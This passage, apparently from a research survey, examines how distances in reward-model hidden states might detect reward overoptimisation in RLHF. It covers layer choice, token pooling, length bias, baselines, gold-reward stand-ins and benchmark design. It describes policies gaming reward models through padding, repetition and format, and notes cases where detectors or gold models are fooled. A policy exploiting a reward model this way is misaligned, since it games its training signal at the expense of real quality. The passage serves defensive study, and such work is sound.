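The main argument for using the last layer is that the reward head takes it as input. If two responses are close there, their rewards must be close too, whereas later layers can amplify a small difference at a middle layer. Suppose two last-token vectors are 0.01 apart at layer 16 and the remaining layers stretch that difference by a factor of 100. At the last layer they are 1 apart, and with ‖w‖ = 5 their rewards can differ by up to 5, even though the two responses look nearly identical at layer 16. AdvPO uses the last layer for the related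 reason that its error bound concerns the head's weights.

The last layer is the most specialised to the training labels, so feature collapse is most likely there. For example, a middle layer may still represent a false date that the last layer has dropped. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) argues that a single score read from the final hidden state compresses much richer information, and it uses the reward model's hidden states as extra features when training a policy. This supports using a vector instead of the score, but not necessarily one from an earlier layer.

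A developer can measure where in the network the preference appears. *reward-lens* (2026) computes the gap between chosen and rejected responses at each layer and finds the depth where it first reaches half its final value. It does this for two 32-layer reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, on about 695 pairs each, covering helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The threshold has to be relative because the final gaps are 4 to 10 units in Skywork-Reward and only 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM. Layers well before the halfway point are probably less specialised to the labels. However, a layer with a small gap may still contain the information, in a direction the reward head doesn't use. Overoptimised responses may also stand out at a different depth from the one where ordinary preferences form.

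Studies of policies disagree about where preferences are clearest. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports that a policy's hidden states are more similar, on average, for two responses with the same preference label than for two with different labels, and that this gap widens with depth. In the deep layers, pairs with more similar states also tend to have smaller differences in reward.

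*Alignment is Localized* (2025) instead finds the preference signal in the middle layers. It uses LASSO, a regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, to relate distances between hidden states at each of 16 layers to the gain in a reward measured by log-probability. Only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient. This is weak evidence that the other layers lack the signal, because LASSO tends to keep only one of several correlated predictors, and neighbouring layers are highly correlated. The result also comes from a small part of one dataset and a single pair of models.

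### The layer test on a reward model

The best-of-N penalty used by Yu and colleagues measures how badly a predictor matches the reward model's hidden state after L layers. They varied L on 100 GSM8K problems with 100 responses each. The table gives the best accuracy at any N and the accuracy at the largest N.

| Layers | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 77% | 2 |
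| 4 | 81% | 77% | 4 |
| 6 | 83% | 78% | 5 |
| 8 | 84% | 81% | 3 |
| 10 | 84% | 84% | 0 |

Final accuracy rose by 7 points from two layers to ten. Yu and colleagues also report a smaller decline at large N with more layers, but the decline grows up to six layers and shrinks only after that. With 100 problems, each percentage point is one problem, and the standard error of each accuracy is about 4 points. Comparisons between depths are somewhat more precise because all depths use the same problems.

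L sets the depth of both the predictor and the target, so the gain could come from either. The predictor alone is a less likely cause, because in their other tests a predictor that matched the target more closely gave lower accuracy. Varying the target's depth while holding the predictor fixed would settle this.

The test also stops at ten layers. That is near the top of a 12-layer DeBERTa but less than halfway up a 24-layer one, so the trend doesn't show that the last layer is best. Because DeBERTa reads text in both directions, every token's vector can reflect the whole response at fairly low layers, unlike in a left-to-right reward model. The paper doesn't specify whether the target is one token's vector or all of them, so these results don't show how to pool tokens.

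Changing the simplified predictor's input and output moved final accuracy by less than a point, a smaller effect than that of depth. Yu and colleagues suggest that learning token vectors from scratch makes the predictor more sensitive to novelty, but that version's accuracy was between those of two versions that shared the reward model's token vectors.

### Middle layers in other tasks

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest case for middle layers. It tested each layer's output as an embedding on 32 text classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often around mid-depth. The pattern held for left-to-right transformers, BERT and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

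One explanation they give is that the last layer becomes too specialised in the network's training objective. Results from image models support the idea that the objective matters. In four image transformers that don't predict their input piece by piece, the layers kept improving up to the last one, while one that does had its best layers in the middle.

Preference training specialises a reward model's last layer for scoring responses instead of predicting the next token. The middle layers may still give better general-purpose embeddings, but embeddings that work well for classification and clustering often separate topics. A layer that separates topics more clearly could be worse for detecting policy drift unless the developer removes the variation between prompts.

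Skean and colleagues also fed unusual text to Pythia-410M, a small left-to-right model. Random tokens made the token vectors more varied, mainly in the first few layers, while repeated tokens made them much less varied, mainly in the middle layers. Garbled text and repetitive text may therefore be easiest to detect at different depths, which is a reason to look at more than one layer.

### Combining several layers

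The simplest way to combine layers is to concatenate their vectors. For 32 layers of 4,096 dimensions, this gives 131,072 dimensions. A full covariance matrix would take about 69 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, and inverting it would require either more than 131,072 reference examples or a stabilising constant. Averaging the layers' vectors keeps the result at 4,096 dimensions but can cancel a shift that appears at only one depth.

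Computing a separate distance at each layer takes far less memory, about 2 gigabytes for all 32 covariance matrices. This gives each response 32 scores, which the developer can combine into one. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) compared ways to do so on text classifiers built from BERT and similar encoders. Its benchmark has more than 180 pairings of a familiar dataset with an unfamiliar one, in four languages. The best layer varied between pairings and was rarely the last. The paper reports average AUROCs for two underlying scores, Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity to the closest training example.

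| How the layers are used | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Layer vectors merged, then scored once | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Plain average of layer scores | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Isolation forest on layer scores | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Data depth on layer scores | 0.81 | 0.99 |

An isolation forest counts how many random splits it takes to separate a point from the others. Data depth measures how central a point is by projecting the data onto many random directions and checking how much of it lies on either side of the point. Both methods learn what ordinary layer scores look like from the training data, without any unfamiliar examples.

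Averaging the raw scores across layers did badly for Mahalanobis distance, probably because layers have different scales. Suppose ordinary responses score 10 ± 1 at one layer and 1,000 ± 300 at another. A response with scores of 16 and 1,000 is 6 standard deviations above the mean at the first of these layers, but its average is only 508, compared with 505 for ordinary responses. Standardising each layer's scores before averaging fixes this.

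A learned combination can also detect scores that are unusual together. Suppose the standardised scores at a middle layer and the last layer have a correlation of 0.9 in the reference set. A response with scores of 2 and 2 has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1, while one with 2 and −1 has a distance of 6.7, though neither of its scores is extreme. The second response has unusual content at the middle layer that has largely disappeared by the last layer, a pattern that feature collapse would produce.

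The 0.99 for cosine similarity is the most relevant figure for preference data because the cosine version needs no classes. But no single combination was best for both underlying scores. The unfamiliar texts came from different datasets, which is a much larger change than early policy drift, and none of the models was a reward model.

### How averaging hides a local defect

At any layer, mean pooling dilutes a defect that affects only a few tokens. Suppose a 400-token response is normal except for a garbled phrase of 20 tokens, each shifted by 6 units along some axis. The mean moves by 20 × 6/400 = 0.3. If the pooled embeddings of ordinary responses have a standard deviation of 0.5 along that axis, the shift is 0.6 standard deviations, and 55% of ordinary responses are at least that far from their mean. Scoring each token separately preserves the full shift of 6.

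Per-token scores still have to be summarised by some rule. The table applies several rules to this response, assuming that ordinary token values are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Summary of the token values | Ordinary response | With 20 defective tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.3 |
| Median | 0 | 0.07 |
| 90th percentile | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 97.5th percentile | 2.0 | 6.0 |
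| Maximum | 2.9 | 7.8 |

A quantile works only if the defect makes up a large enough share of the response. With the same 20 tokens in a 2,000-token response, the 97.5th percentile rises only from 2.0 to 2.2. The maximum still detects them, but it also reacts to a single rare name or unusual symbol that is correct. If the defective tokens are next to each other, averaging the scores within a sliding window of about 20 tokens is a good compromise, because it limits the effect of one odd token without diluting the defect across the whole response.

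The mean is better than the maximum at detecting a small change that affects every token, such as a slightly more formal tone. Suppose the developer centres embeddings on other responses to the same prompt, and this reduces the standard deviation of the mean-pooled values from 0.5 to 0.1. A shift of 0.5 in every token then moves the mean by 5 standard deviations. The maximum rises only from 2.9 to 3.4, which is common among ordinary responses of this length. Centring also makes the garbled phrase detectable from the mean, since its shift of 0.3 is now 3 standard deviations.

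The effect of a garbled phrase on the last token's vector can't be calculated this way. Attention might carry the phrase forward strongly or barely at all, depending on what the network learned, so the developer has to test the effect.

High dimensionality can hide a shifted token just as it can hide a hacked response, so the developer should first project the token vectors onto a small number of directions.

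### Evidence for scoring tokens separately

The most thorough comparison of pooled and per-token distances is in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, by Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues. They tested whether distances predict poor answers from the general language models Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets of summaries and questions. They scored the distances with the prediction rejection ratio, which is based on the quality of the answers that remain as the most distant are discarded first. The ratio is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

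Distances between pooled embeddings scored close to zero or below in most cases. They gave useful results only on GSM8K, and even there they didn't beat the model's probability for the answer. They usually worked best at the last layer.

For the per-token version, Vazhentsev and colleagues fitted a mean and covariance to individual token vectors, then averaged the squared Mahalanobis distances of all tokens in a new answer. This version beat the pooled one on every dataset except one of dialogue summaries, where the two were similar. It worked best with middle layers in nearly all cases.

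Averaging comes into both versions, so the order of the steps must matter. For any response,

average squared distance of its tokens = squared distance of its mean + spread of its tokens around that mean.

In the garbled example, the average squared distance rises from 1 to 2.8. Only 0.09 of this comes from the mean. The rest comes from the spread among tokens, and pooling them before computing the distance discards it.

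The same equation implies that repetitive text, a common result of overoptimisation, can look more typical than ordinary text. Skean and colleagues' finding suggests that repetition reduces the spread at middle layers. Suppose an ordinary response has a spread of 1 and its mean at the centre, while a repetitive one has a spread of 0.2 and its mean 0.5 from the centre. The repetitive response has an average squared distance of 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45, compared with 1 for the ordinary response. A developer who averages token distances should therefore track the spread separately and treat unusually low values as a warning too.

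Vazhentsev and colleagues fitted their means and covariances only to tokens from answers that met a quality threshold, which improved the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets. Their score therefore partly measures resemblance to good answers rather than familiarity to a model.

They also combined layers by training a linear regression to predict answer quality from the per-token scores of all layers and the answer's probability. On TruthfulQA, the ratio was 0.35 when training and test questions came from the same dataset but 0.12 when the regression was trained on other datasets. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it fell from 0.82 to 0.68. Learned layer weights may therefore become less reliable when the responses have shifted. However, the method adds only 5% to 8% to the running time, compared with 315% to 700% for methods that sample several answers.

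Pooled vectors can still contain information that a distance computed from them misses. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) averaged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's token vectors over each solution to a maths problem, reduced the result to 50 dimensions and trained a linear classifier to recognise correct solutions. Accuracy was about 80% at every layer. The classifier learned the relevant direction from correctness labels, which a Mahalanobis distance doesn't use.

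The reference set also matters. Mondorf and colleagues' mean-pooled distances did predict wrong answers, but their references came only from versions of the same problem. The failure of mean pooling may therefore come partly from not controlling for the prompt.

### How length affects the score

Averaging T independent token values with variance σ² gives a mean with variance σ²/T, so the means of short responses vary more. Suppose σ = 1, all responses in the reference set have 400 tokens, and nothing else varies between them. Their means have a standard deviation of 0.05. The means of ordinary 25-token responses have a standard deviation of 0.2, so a distance threshold that flags 1% of the long responses flags 52% of the short ones.

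Other variation between responses weakens the length effect. The variance of the pooled value is A + B/T, where A is the variance that remains however long the responses are, and B is the token noise. With B = 1, the same threshold flags 1.6% of the short responses if √A = 0.5, but 20% if √A = 0.1. Centring on the prompt improves detection of drift, but it also reduces A and so makes the length effect worse.

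Token vectors aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. If the correlation between tokens k positions apart is 0.8ᵏ, the variance of the mean is about nine times what it would be for independent tokens, so averaging 400 tokens reduces the noise only as much as averaging 44 independent ones. The mean for a short response is therefore noisier than its token count suggests.

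A maximum has the opposite bias, since a longer response is more likely to contain an extreme token. To flag 1% of ordinary responses, the threshold in the example would have to be 3.5 for 50 tokens, 4.1 for 400 and 4.4 for 2,000. The 50-token threshold would flag 33% of ordinary 2,000-token responses. Quantiles don't rise steadily with length, though they are noisy for short responses.

A developer can correct for length by estimating A and B from the reference set, or by comparing each response only with references of similar length. After either correction, the distance no longer shows when a response is unusually long or short. Policies often learn to pad their answers, so it makes sense to monitor length separately.

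### Long prompts, templates and truncation

Averaging over the prompt and response together gives a long prompt most of the weight. It also stops the prompt's contribution from canceling in difference vectors when the responses have different lengths, and that cancellation is what makes difference vectors useful. Suppose a 2,000-token prompt averages 10 on some topic axis, and two responses to it, one of 100 tokens and one of 500, both average 0. The joint means are about 9.5 and 8.0, so they differ by 1.5 on the topic axis even though the responses don't. Averaging over only the response tokens avoids this.

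Chat templates cause a smaller version of the same problem. They add tokens that mark the start and end of each turn, and any inside the averaged span can have nearly the same vectors in every response. Five such tokens with a value of 20 in one dimension add 2 to the mean of a 50-token span but only 0.25 to the mean of a 400-token span, so a difference in length affects the distance between responses. The developer should leave these tokens out of averages and per-token scores.

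Last-token pooling must use the token from which the head computes the reward. The final position may instead hold padding, which software often adds to short responses to process several at once, or a line break, which some templates add after the end marker. A simple test is to multiply the extracted vector by the head's weights and add any constant the head uses. If the result isn't the model's reward, the vector comes from the wrong token or the wrong stage of the network.

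A response that reaches the token limit may have no end-of-text marker. Its last vector then comes from an ordinary word, and may be far from the reference set only because the references all end with a marker. If standard reward models give meaningful outputs only near the end of the text, the reward at that word is also unreliable. Appending a marker makes the vectors comparable, but the model then scores an answer that stops mid-sentence, which may also be unusual in the preference data.

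Yu and colleagues set response limits of 500 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on the harder benchmarks to avoid cutting off answers before they reached a conclusion. An answer cut off at the limit would lack the required final line, so truncation might explain some of the badly formatted answers that their penalty removed. Computing the results with and without the responses that hit the limit would separate this effect from a real change in the text.

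## How to test one choice against another

Most experiments so far change more than one of these choices at once, so their results seldom show which one made the difference. A fair comparison has to start by specifying what the distance is meant to predict.

### Three targets

Developers use distances to predict three different things, each with its own usual measure.

1. Does a response come from a shifted dataset, such as translated text? The usual measure is AUROC.
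2. How large is the reward model's error on it? The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation between the distance and the error against a gold reward. It is 1 if the two orderings match and 0 if they are unrelated.
3. How much does optimisation improve when the distance serves as a penalty? The usual measure is the gold reward at a fixed optimisation budget, such as best-of-N with the same N.

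The second target needs a definition of error, because two reward models' scores have different offsets and scales. Gao and colleagues rescale every model's scores and shift them so that the initial policy averages zero. To compare responses to one prompt, a developer should also subtract that prompt's average from each model's scores. If a response is then 1.5 above average on the learned reward and 0.5 below average on the gold reward, the reward model overrates it by 2. The sign of the error matters because a penalty helps with overrated responses but harms underrated ones.

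Researchers studying image classifiers encountered the difference between the first two targets earlier. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) notes that the AUROC for outliers and the AUROC for mistakes use the same formula and differ only in the label. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) explains that failure detection doesn't treat a shifted image as a problem if the classifier still labels it correctly. The AUROCs for translated summaries in LeVine and colleagues' experiment measure only the first target.

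A choice can beat the alternative on the first target but fail on the second. In a hypothetical example, the reference set contains plain cooking answers, and the reward model scores padded answers too highly.

| Answer | Reward model's error | Distance in a search encoder | Distance in the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, padded | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Cooking, plain | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
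| Maths, padded | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Maths, plain | 0.3 | 5.2 | 0.9 |

The search encoder detects maths answers with an AUROC of 100%, compared with 75% for the reward model. But its rank correlation with error is 0, while the reward model's is 1. The search encoder would also fail as a penalty, because it places each padded answer slightly closer to the reference set than the plain one.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement within an ensemble tracks its error in predicting preferences. They trained an oracle on a full set of human comparisons between summaries, then trained an ensemble on part of the data with labels sampled from the oracle. They measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's and the oracle's preference probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the difference in reward between two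 summaries, so any offset shared by all summaries for a prompt cancels out. The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and this error was never above 0.36.

A good result on the second target doesn't guarantee one on the third. Rank correlation ignores the scale of the distance, which a penalty depends on, and a policy may produce responses unlike any in the stored samples, with large errors but small distances. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods for reward models, leaves out reinforcement learning because it would add confounding variables. This makes the comparison of scores cleaner but leaves the third target untested.

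### Everything rises during training

Many tests of the second target use responses from an entire training run. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence from the initial policy rises throughout reinforcement learning, roughly with the square of the step number without a KL penalty. They also saw optimised policies produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. If distance and reward error both rise during training, they will correlate even if the distance contains no information about which responses are wrong.

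The next table gives invented values for four responses to one prompt at each of three checkpoints. Each cell lists the distance, then the error.

| Step | KL | Mean length | A | B | C | D | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 3, 0 | 3, 2 | 0 |
| 500 | 10 | 300 | 5, 4 | 5, 6 | 7, 4 | 7, 6 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 400 | 9, 8 | 9, 10 | 11, 8 | 11, 10 | 0 |
| All steps | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.91 |

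The distance has a pooled correlation of 0.91 with the error, which is lower than the 0.96 for the step number alone. Mean length does as well as the step number, and KL reaches 0.92. At any one step, the distance doesn't help identify the responses with larger errors. Best-of-N and GRPO compare responses to the same prompt from the same policy, so a penalty based on this distance would only add noise.

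Pooling across prompts has the same effect if hard prompts produce both larger distances and larger errors. A developer should compute the correlation separately for each prompt at each checkpoint, then average. With 16 responses per prompt and no true relationship, the correlation for one prompt has a standard error of about 0.26, but the average over 200 prompts has a standard error of 0.02.

Some published evidence for distances may partly reflect these trends. In AdvPO's gold-reward experiment, uncertainty and reward error rose together during training, so the comparison is between training steps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* compares one policy's hidden states on eight overoptimised and eight normal responses and finds clear differences in similarity. The 16 responses come from different prompt-response pairs, so a difference in length or topic could produce the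 same pattern.

Length can also vary within a prompt and a step. Suppose the distance has a correlation of 0.4 with error and 0.7 with length, and length has a correlation of 0.5 with error. The partial correlation between distance and error, with length held constant, is

(0.4 − 0.7 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.08.

In that case, the distance adds almost nothing to a token count. It may still detect real overoptimisation if the reward model overrates padding, but a token count would detect it with less computation.

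A low correlation at the first checkpoint isn't enough to reject a score, because ordinary responses may vary too little in distance for a correlation to show. Bukharin and colleagues found a much stronger link between disagreement and gold reward among attacks than among SFT responses. The test should include checkpoints after the gold reward has peaked, with results given for each checkpoint as well as the average.

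Evidence from comparing steps is still relevant if the developer wants an alarm for a whole run rather than a penalty on single responses. Each run then counts as one observation, so the developer needs many runs whose gold reward peaks at different steps. The test is whether the alarm goes off near those peaks and does so better than a fixed step limit.

### Changing one choice at a time

The cheapest fair comparison needs no new training. The developer freezes one reward model, collects a pool of responses from several checkpoints, and stores a gold score for each. Every distance then scores the same responses. The choices to cross are:

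- three units: the response with its prompt, the same vector centred on other responses to that prompt, and the difference from one fixed SFT response
- two reference sets: the preference dataset and SFT samples
- three encoders: the reward model, its untuned base model and a general embedding model
- three depths: halfway, three-quarters of the way up and the last layer.

There is no need to test embedding the prompt alone, because every response to a prompt would then have the same distance. With one pooling rule, the remaining options give 54 combinations. Seven of these differ from the default in a single choice. Those that differ in more than one show whether choices interact, for example whether centring matters less with an encoder that discards the topic. Computing all 54 is feasible because one pass through an encoder produces the vectors at every depth.

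When testing one choice, the developer should keep the other settings fixed, including the distance formula, the number of reference examples and the number of dimensions after projection. Otherwise, an apparent difference between encoders may come from comparing 128 dimensions with 4,096, as may have happened with InfoRM. The developer should pick the best combination on one set of prompts and report its result on another. If all 54 scores were independent and had no true correlation, with a standard error of 0.02 each, the best would still show a correlation of about 0.04 by chance.

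The common gold-reward design can't compare the preference data with reference-policy samples as reference sets, because both come from the same distribution. Gao and colleagues, and later Coste and colleagues, took both responses in each labelled pair from the starting policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, did the same at larger scale, with 600 responses from one policy for each of 1,000 prompts. Their pool is an excellent size for comparisons within a prompt, but to compare the two reference sets, some of the labelled responses must come from other models.

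One method in RewardUQ, a Bayesian linear head, scores the embedding z of a single response by √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H has the same form as M_diff, the matrix of chosen-minus-rejected differences. The prompt can therefore dominate the score. To isolate the effect of scoring single responses, a developer could replace z with the difference between two responses' embeddings and keep everything else the same.

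In RewardUQ, methods with a frozen language model did much better when that model was already a reward model than when it was a generic one. This is a good reason to start from a reward model, but it doesn't show whether the distances themselves are better. Changing the encoder also changes the rewards, and the ranking score depends on accuracy as well as uncertainty.

#### Baselines

Each distance should compete with four simpler scores on the same responses.

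The first is the number of tokens. The second is log(π/π_ref), the contribution of a single response to KL divergence.

The third baseline is the reward itself, which is harder to beat than it seems. If the learned reward is the gold reward plus independent noise of equal variance, it has a correlation of 0.71 with its own signed error, because the highest scores tend to include the most favourable noise. Last-layer Mahalanobis distance also rises with extreme rewards, so part of its correlation with the error comes from the reward alone. A useful distance should still predict the error among responses with similar rewards.

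The fourth is a small ensemble, such as the five reward models with different seeds that Coste and colleagues used. To remove the prompt offsets, the developer should subtract each member's average reward for the prompt before computing the variance. RewardUQ instead adds a training term that pushes the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. Five models require five forward passes, while a distance in the reward model's own features adds almost no compute. For this reason, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) recommend comparing methods at matched compute in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

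### Tuning the penalty

The third target needs actual optimisation, starting with best-of-N because it can reuse the stored pool. Gao and colleagues use an estimator that gets the result for every smaller N from one large sample. Sort n responses by penalised reward from lowest to highest. The response at position i is the winner among N random draws without replacement with probability

C(i−1, N−1) / C(n, N),

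where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For n = 4 and N = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold reward without any new sampling.

The same penalty weight λ produces a much larger penalty with a distance that is typically 30 than with one that is typically 0.3. A fair comparison has four steps.

1. Standardise each distance to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on held-out SFT responses.
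2. Try the same number of weights for each method over the same range, including zero.
3. Choose the best weight by gold reward on validation prompts.
4. Report the result on test prompts, along with the results for the other weights.

The baselines also need tuning. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, while two of the ensemble methods needed only 0.01. Comparing them all at 0.01 would have exaggerated the ensembles' advantage. Coste and colleagues instead chose the KL penalty that gave each method its best final performance. This is fairer, but reporting the same runs used to choose the penalty makes every method look slightly better than it is.

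*EnGRICH* (2026) is a useful template for reinforcement learning tests. It trains four policies for 100 steps with the same prompts, starting weights, settings and generation budget, so that only the frozen reward model differs. Its evaluators are independent of those reward models. A test of distances would also keep the reward model the same and change only the penalty.

Comparing runs after a fixed number of steps can favour a penalty that only slows training. Suppose the gold reward peaks at 1.0 after 500 steps and falls to 0.4 by step 1,500. A penalty that makes the policy move along the same path at a third of the speed would reach 1.0 at step 1,500. It would score 0.6 higher than the original run at that step, but stopping the original run at step 500 would have given the same reward. Gao and colleagues found that their KL penalty worked like this and did not measurably improve the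 gold reward at a given KL. A developer should compare peak gold rewards as well as final ones, and plot both against KL.

The KL budget, K, also has to be large enough for something to go wrong. Aouad and colleagues find that achievable gold reward grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons. In their theory, K should grow with log M, so ten times as many labels would support only about 2.3 more nats. If K is far below this limit, even a good penalty has little to correct.

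### Keeping reference examples out of the test

A nearest-neighbour distance is zero for any response in the reference set, because the response is its own neighbour. Mahalanobis distance is also biased low for reference responses, but the bias is harder to notice. Suppose a developer fits a mean and covariance to 2,000 normally distributed vectors in 1,000 dimensions. Those vectors have an average squared distance of about 1,000, while new vectors from the same distribution average about 2,000. A detector would separate the two groups almost perfectly, although the distribution has not shifted. With 100,000 reference vectors, the new ones average about 1,010.

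The data should be split by prompt, because removing only the tested response can leave another response to the same prompt in the reference set. One part is for fitting the distance, one for setting the threshold and tuning λ, and one for testing. Both orders of a difference vector should go in the same part. The ordinary responses in the test should also come from pairs that the reward model didn't train on, because the network may represent memorised examples differently.

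### Stand-ins for truth

All of these tests need a measure of true quality. Four are available, and each can favour some distances over others.

| Stand-in | Advantage | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model | Scores every response on a continuous scale | Misses errors it shares with the smaller model |
| Checkable answer | Doesn't depend on a learned judge | Covers few tasks and may reward format |
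| Another model's labels | Covers open-ended tasks | May favour length and style |
| Human judgement | Closest to the actual goal | Noisy, expensive and open to shortcuts |

A gold reward model makes large experiments possible. Coste and colleagues estimate that generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts takes about 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor. That is a long time, but no team could collect 12.5 million human ratings. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models' errors may be correlated, and that the design leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want. Choosing a gold model from a different family reduces the correlation but doesn't remove it.

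The gold model can also misjudge the strange responses that the test is about. Bukharin and colleagues used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the ground truth in their synthetic experiments, but their attacks also fooled it. Aouad and colleagues used a later model from the same series as their gold model. A developer should have people check the gold scores of the most distant responses before trusting any correlation that depends on those scores.

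The way noise is added to the gold model's labels also matters. Coste and colleagues mislabel 25% of pairs at random, so clear cases are as likely to be wrong as close ones. Aouad and colleagues' noisy variant samples labels from the Bradley-Terry model, so most errors fall on close pairs. This seems more like human disagreement, and the reward model trains on fewer wrong labels for clear cases.

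Checkable answers are usually just right or wrong, so there is no error size to rank. The measure within a prompt is then the distance's AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones, preferably among answers with similar rewards. A distance can do well just by recognising the answer format, as may have happened in *From Curiosity to Caution*, so these tests also need a simple format filter as a baseline.

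Labels from a language model may reflect the same preferences being tested. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that users tend to prefer longer responses and that reward models can learn this bias. If the language model judging the responses shares the bias, it will rate padded responses as better, and a distance that correctly flags padding will look wrong. Length-controlled evaluation, which adjusts for length, partly corrects this.

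Human labellers can also take shortcuts. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries but produced a model that copied the first sentences of each article. The researchers blamed time pressure, which led labellers to treat copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Labelling is also slow. At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would take one person over four years of full-time work, so it is best to collect human labels for the responses where two candidate distances disagree most.

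### Test sets from 2024 to 2026

Several newer benchmarks test whether scores on fixed pairs predict the result of optimisation. They evaluate reward models rather than distances, but they can supply responses and show which kinds of test are informative. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) predict a trained policy's performance from human preferences and checkable answers, because running the full training pipeline for each reward model is too expensive. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

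A reward model's accuracy on preference pairs is a limited guide to how well a policy trained against it will perform. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two, and policies could overoptimise reward models of similar accuracy quite differently. *RewardBench 2* (2025) gives results for eight strong reward models that it classes as on-policy. Their benchmark scores range from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained against them with PPO all score between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. The correlation between the two scores is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight models.

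*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) recommends many comparisons per test, responses from a variety of models, and pairs that differ as little as possible except in correctness. Such pairs prevent a distance from succeeding through length or style alone. Samples from the policy being optimised are still needed, because a fixed set can't contain a flaw that the policy has yet to find. The paper's presentation recommends spending a fixed budget on more responses per prompt before adding prompts, which also suits a comparison of distances.

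Kim and colleagues also warn against treating overoptimisation as the only thing to predict. Benchmark designs that correlated extremely well with the degree of overoptimisation correlated less well with some measures of downstream performance. A distance could likewise flag overoptimised text reliably but also penalise good answers that the starting policy seldom wrote, so the test has to include the gold reward after optimisation.
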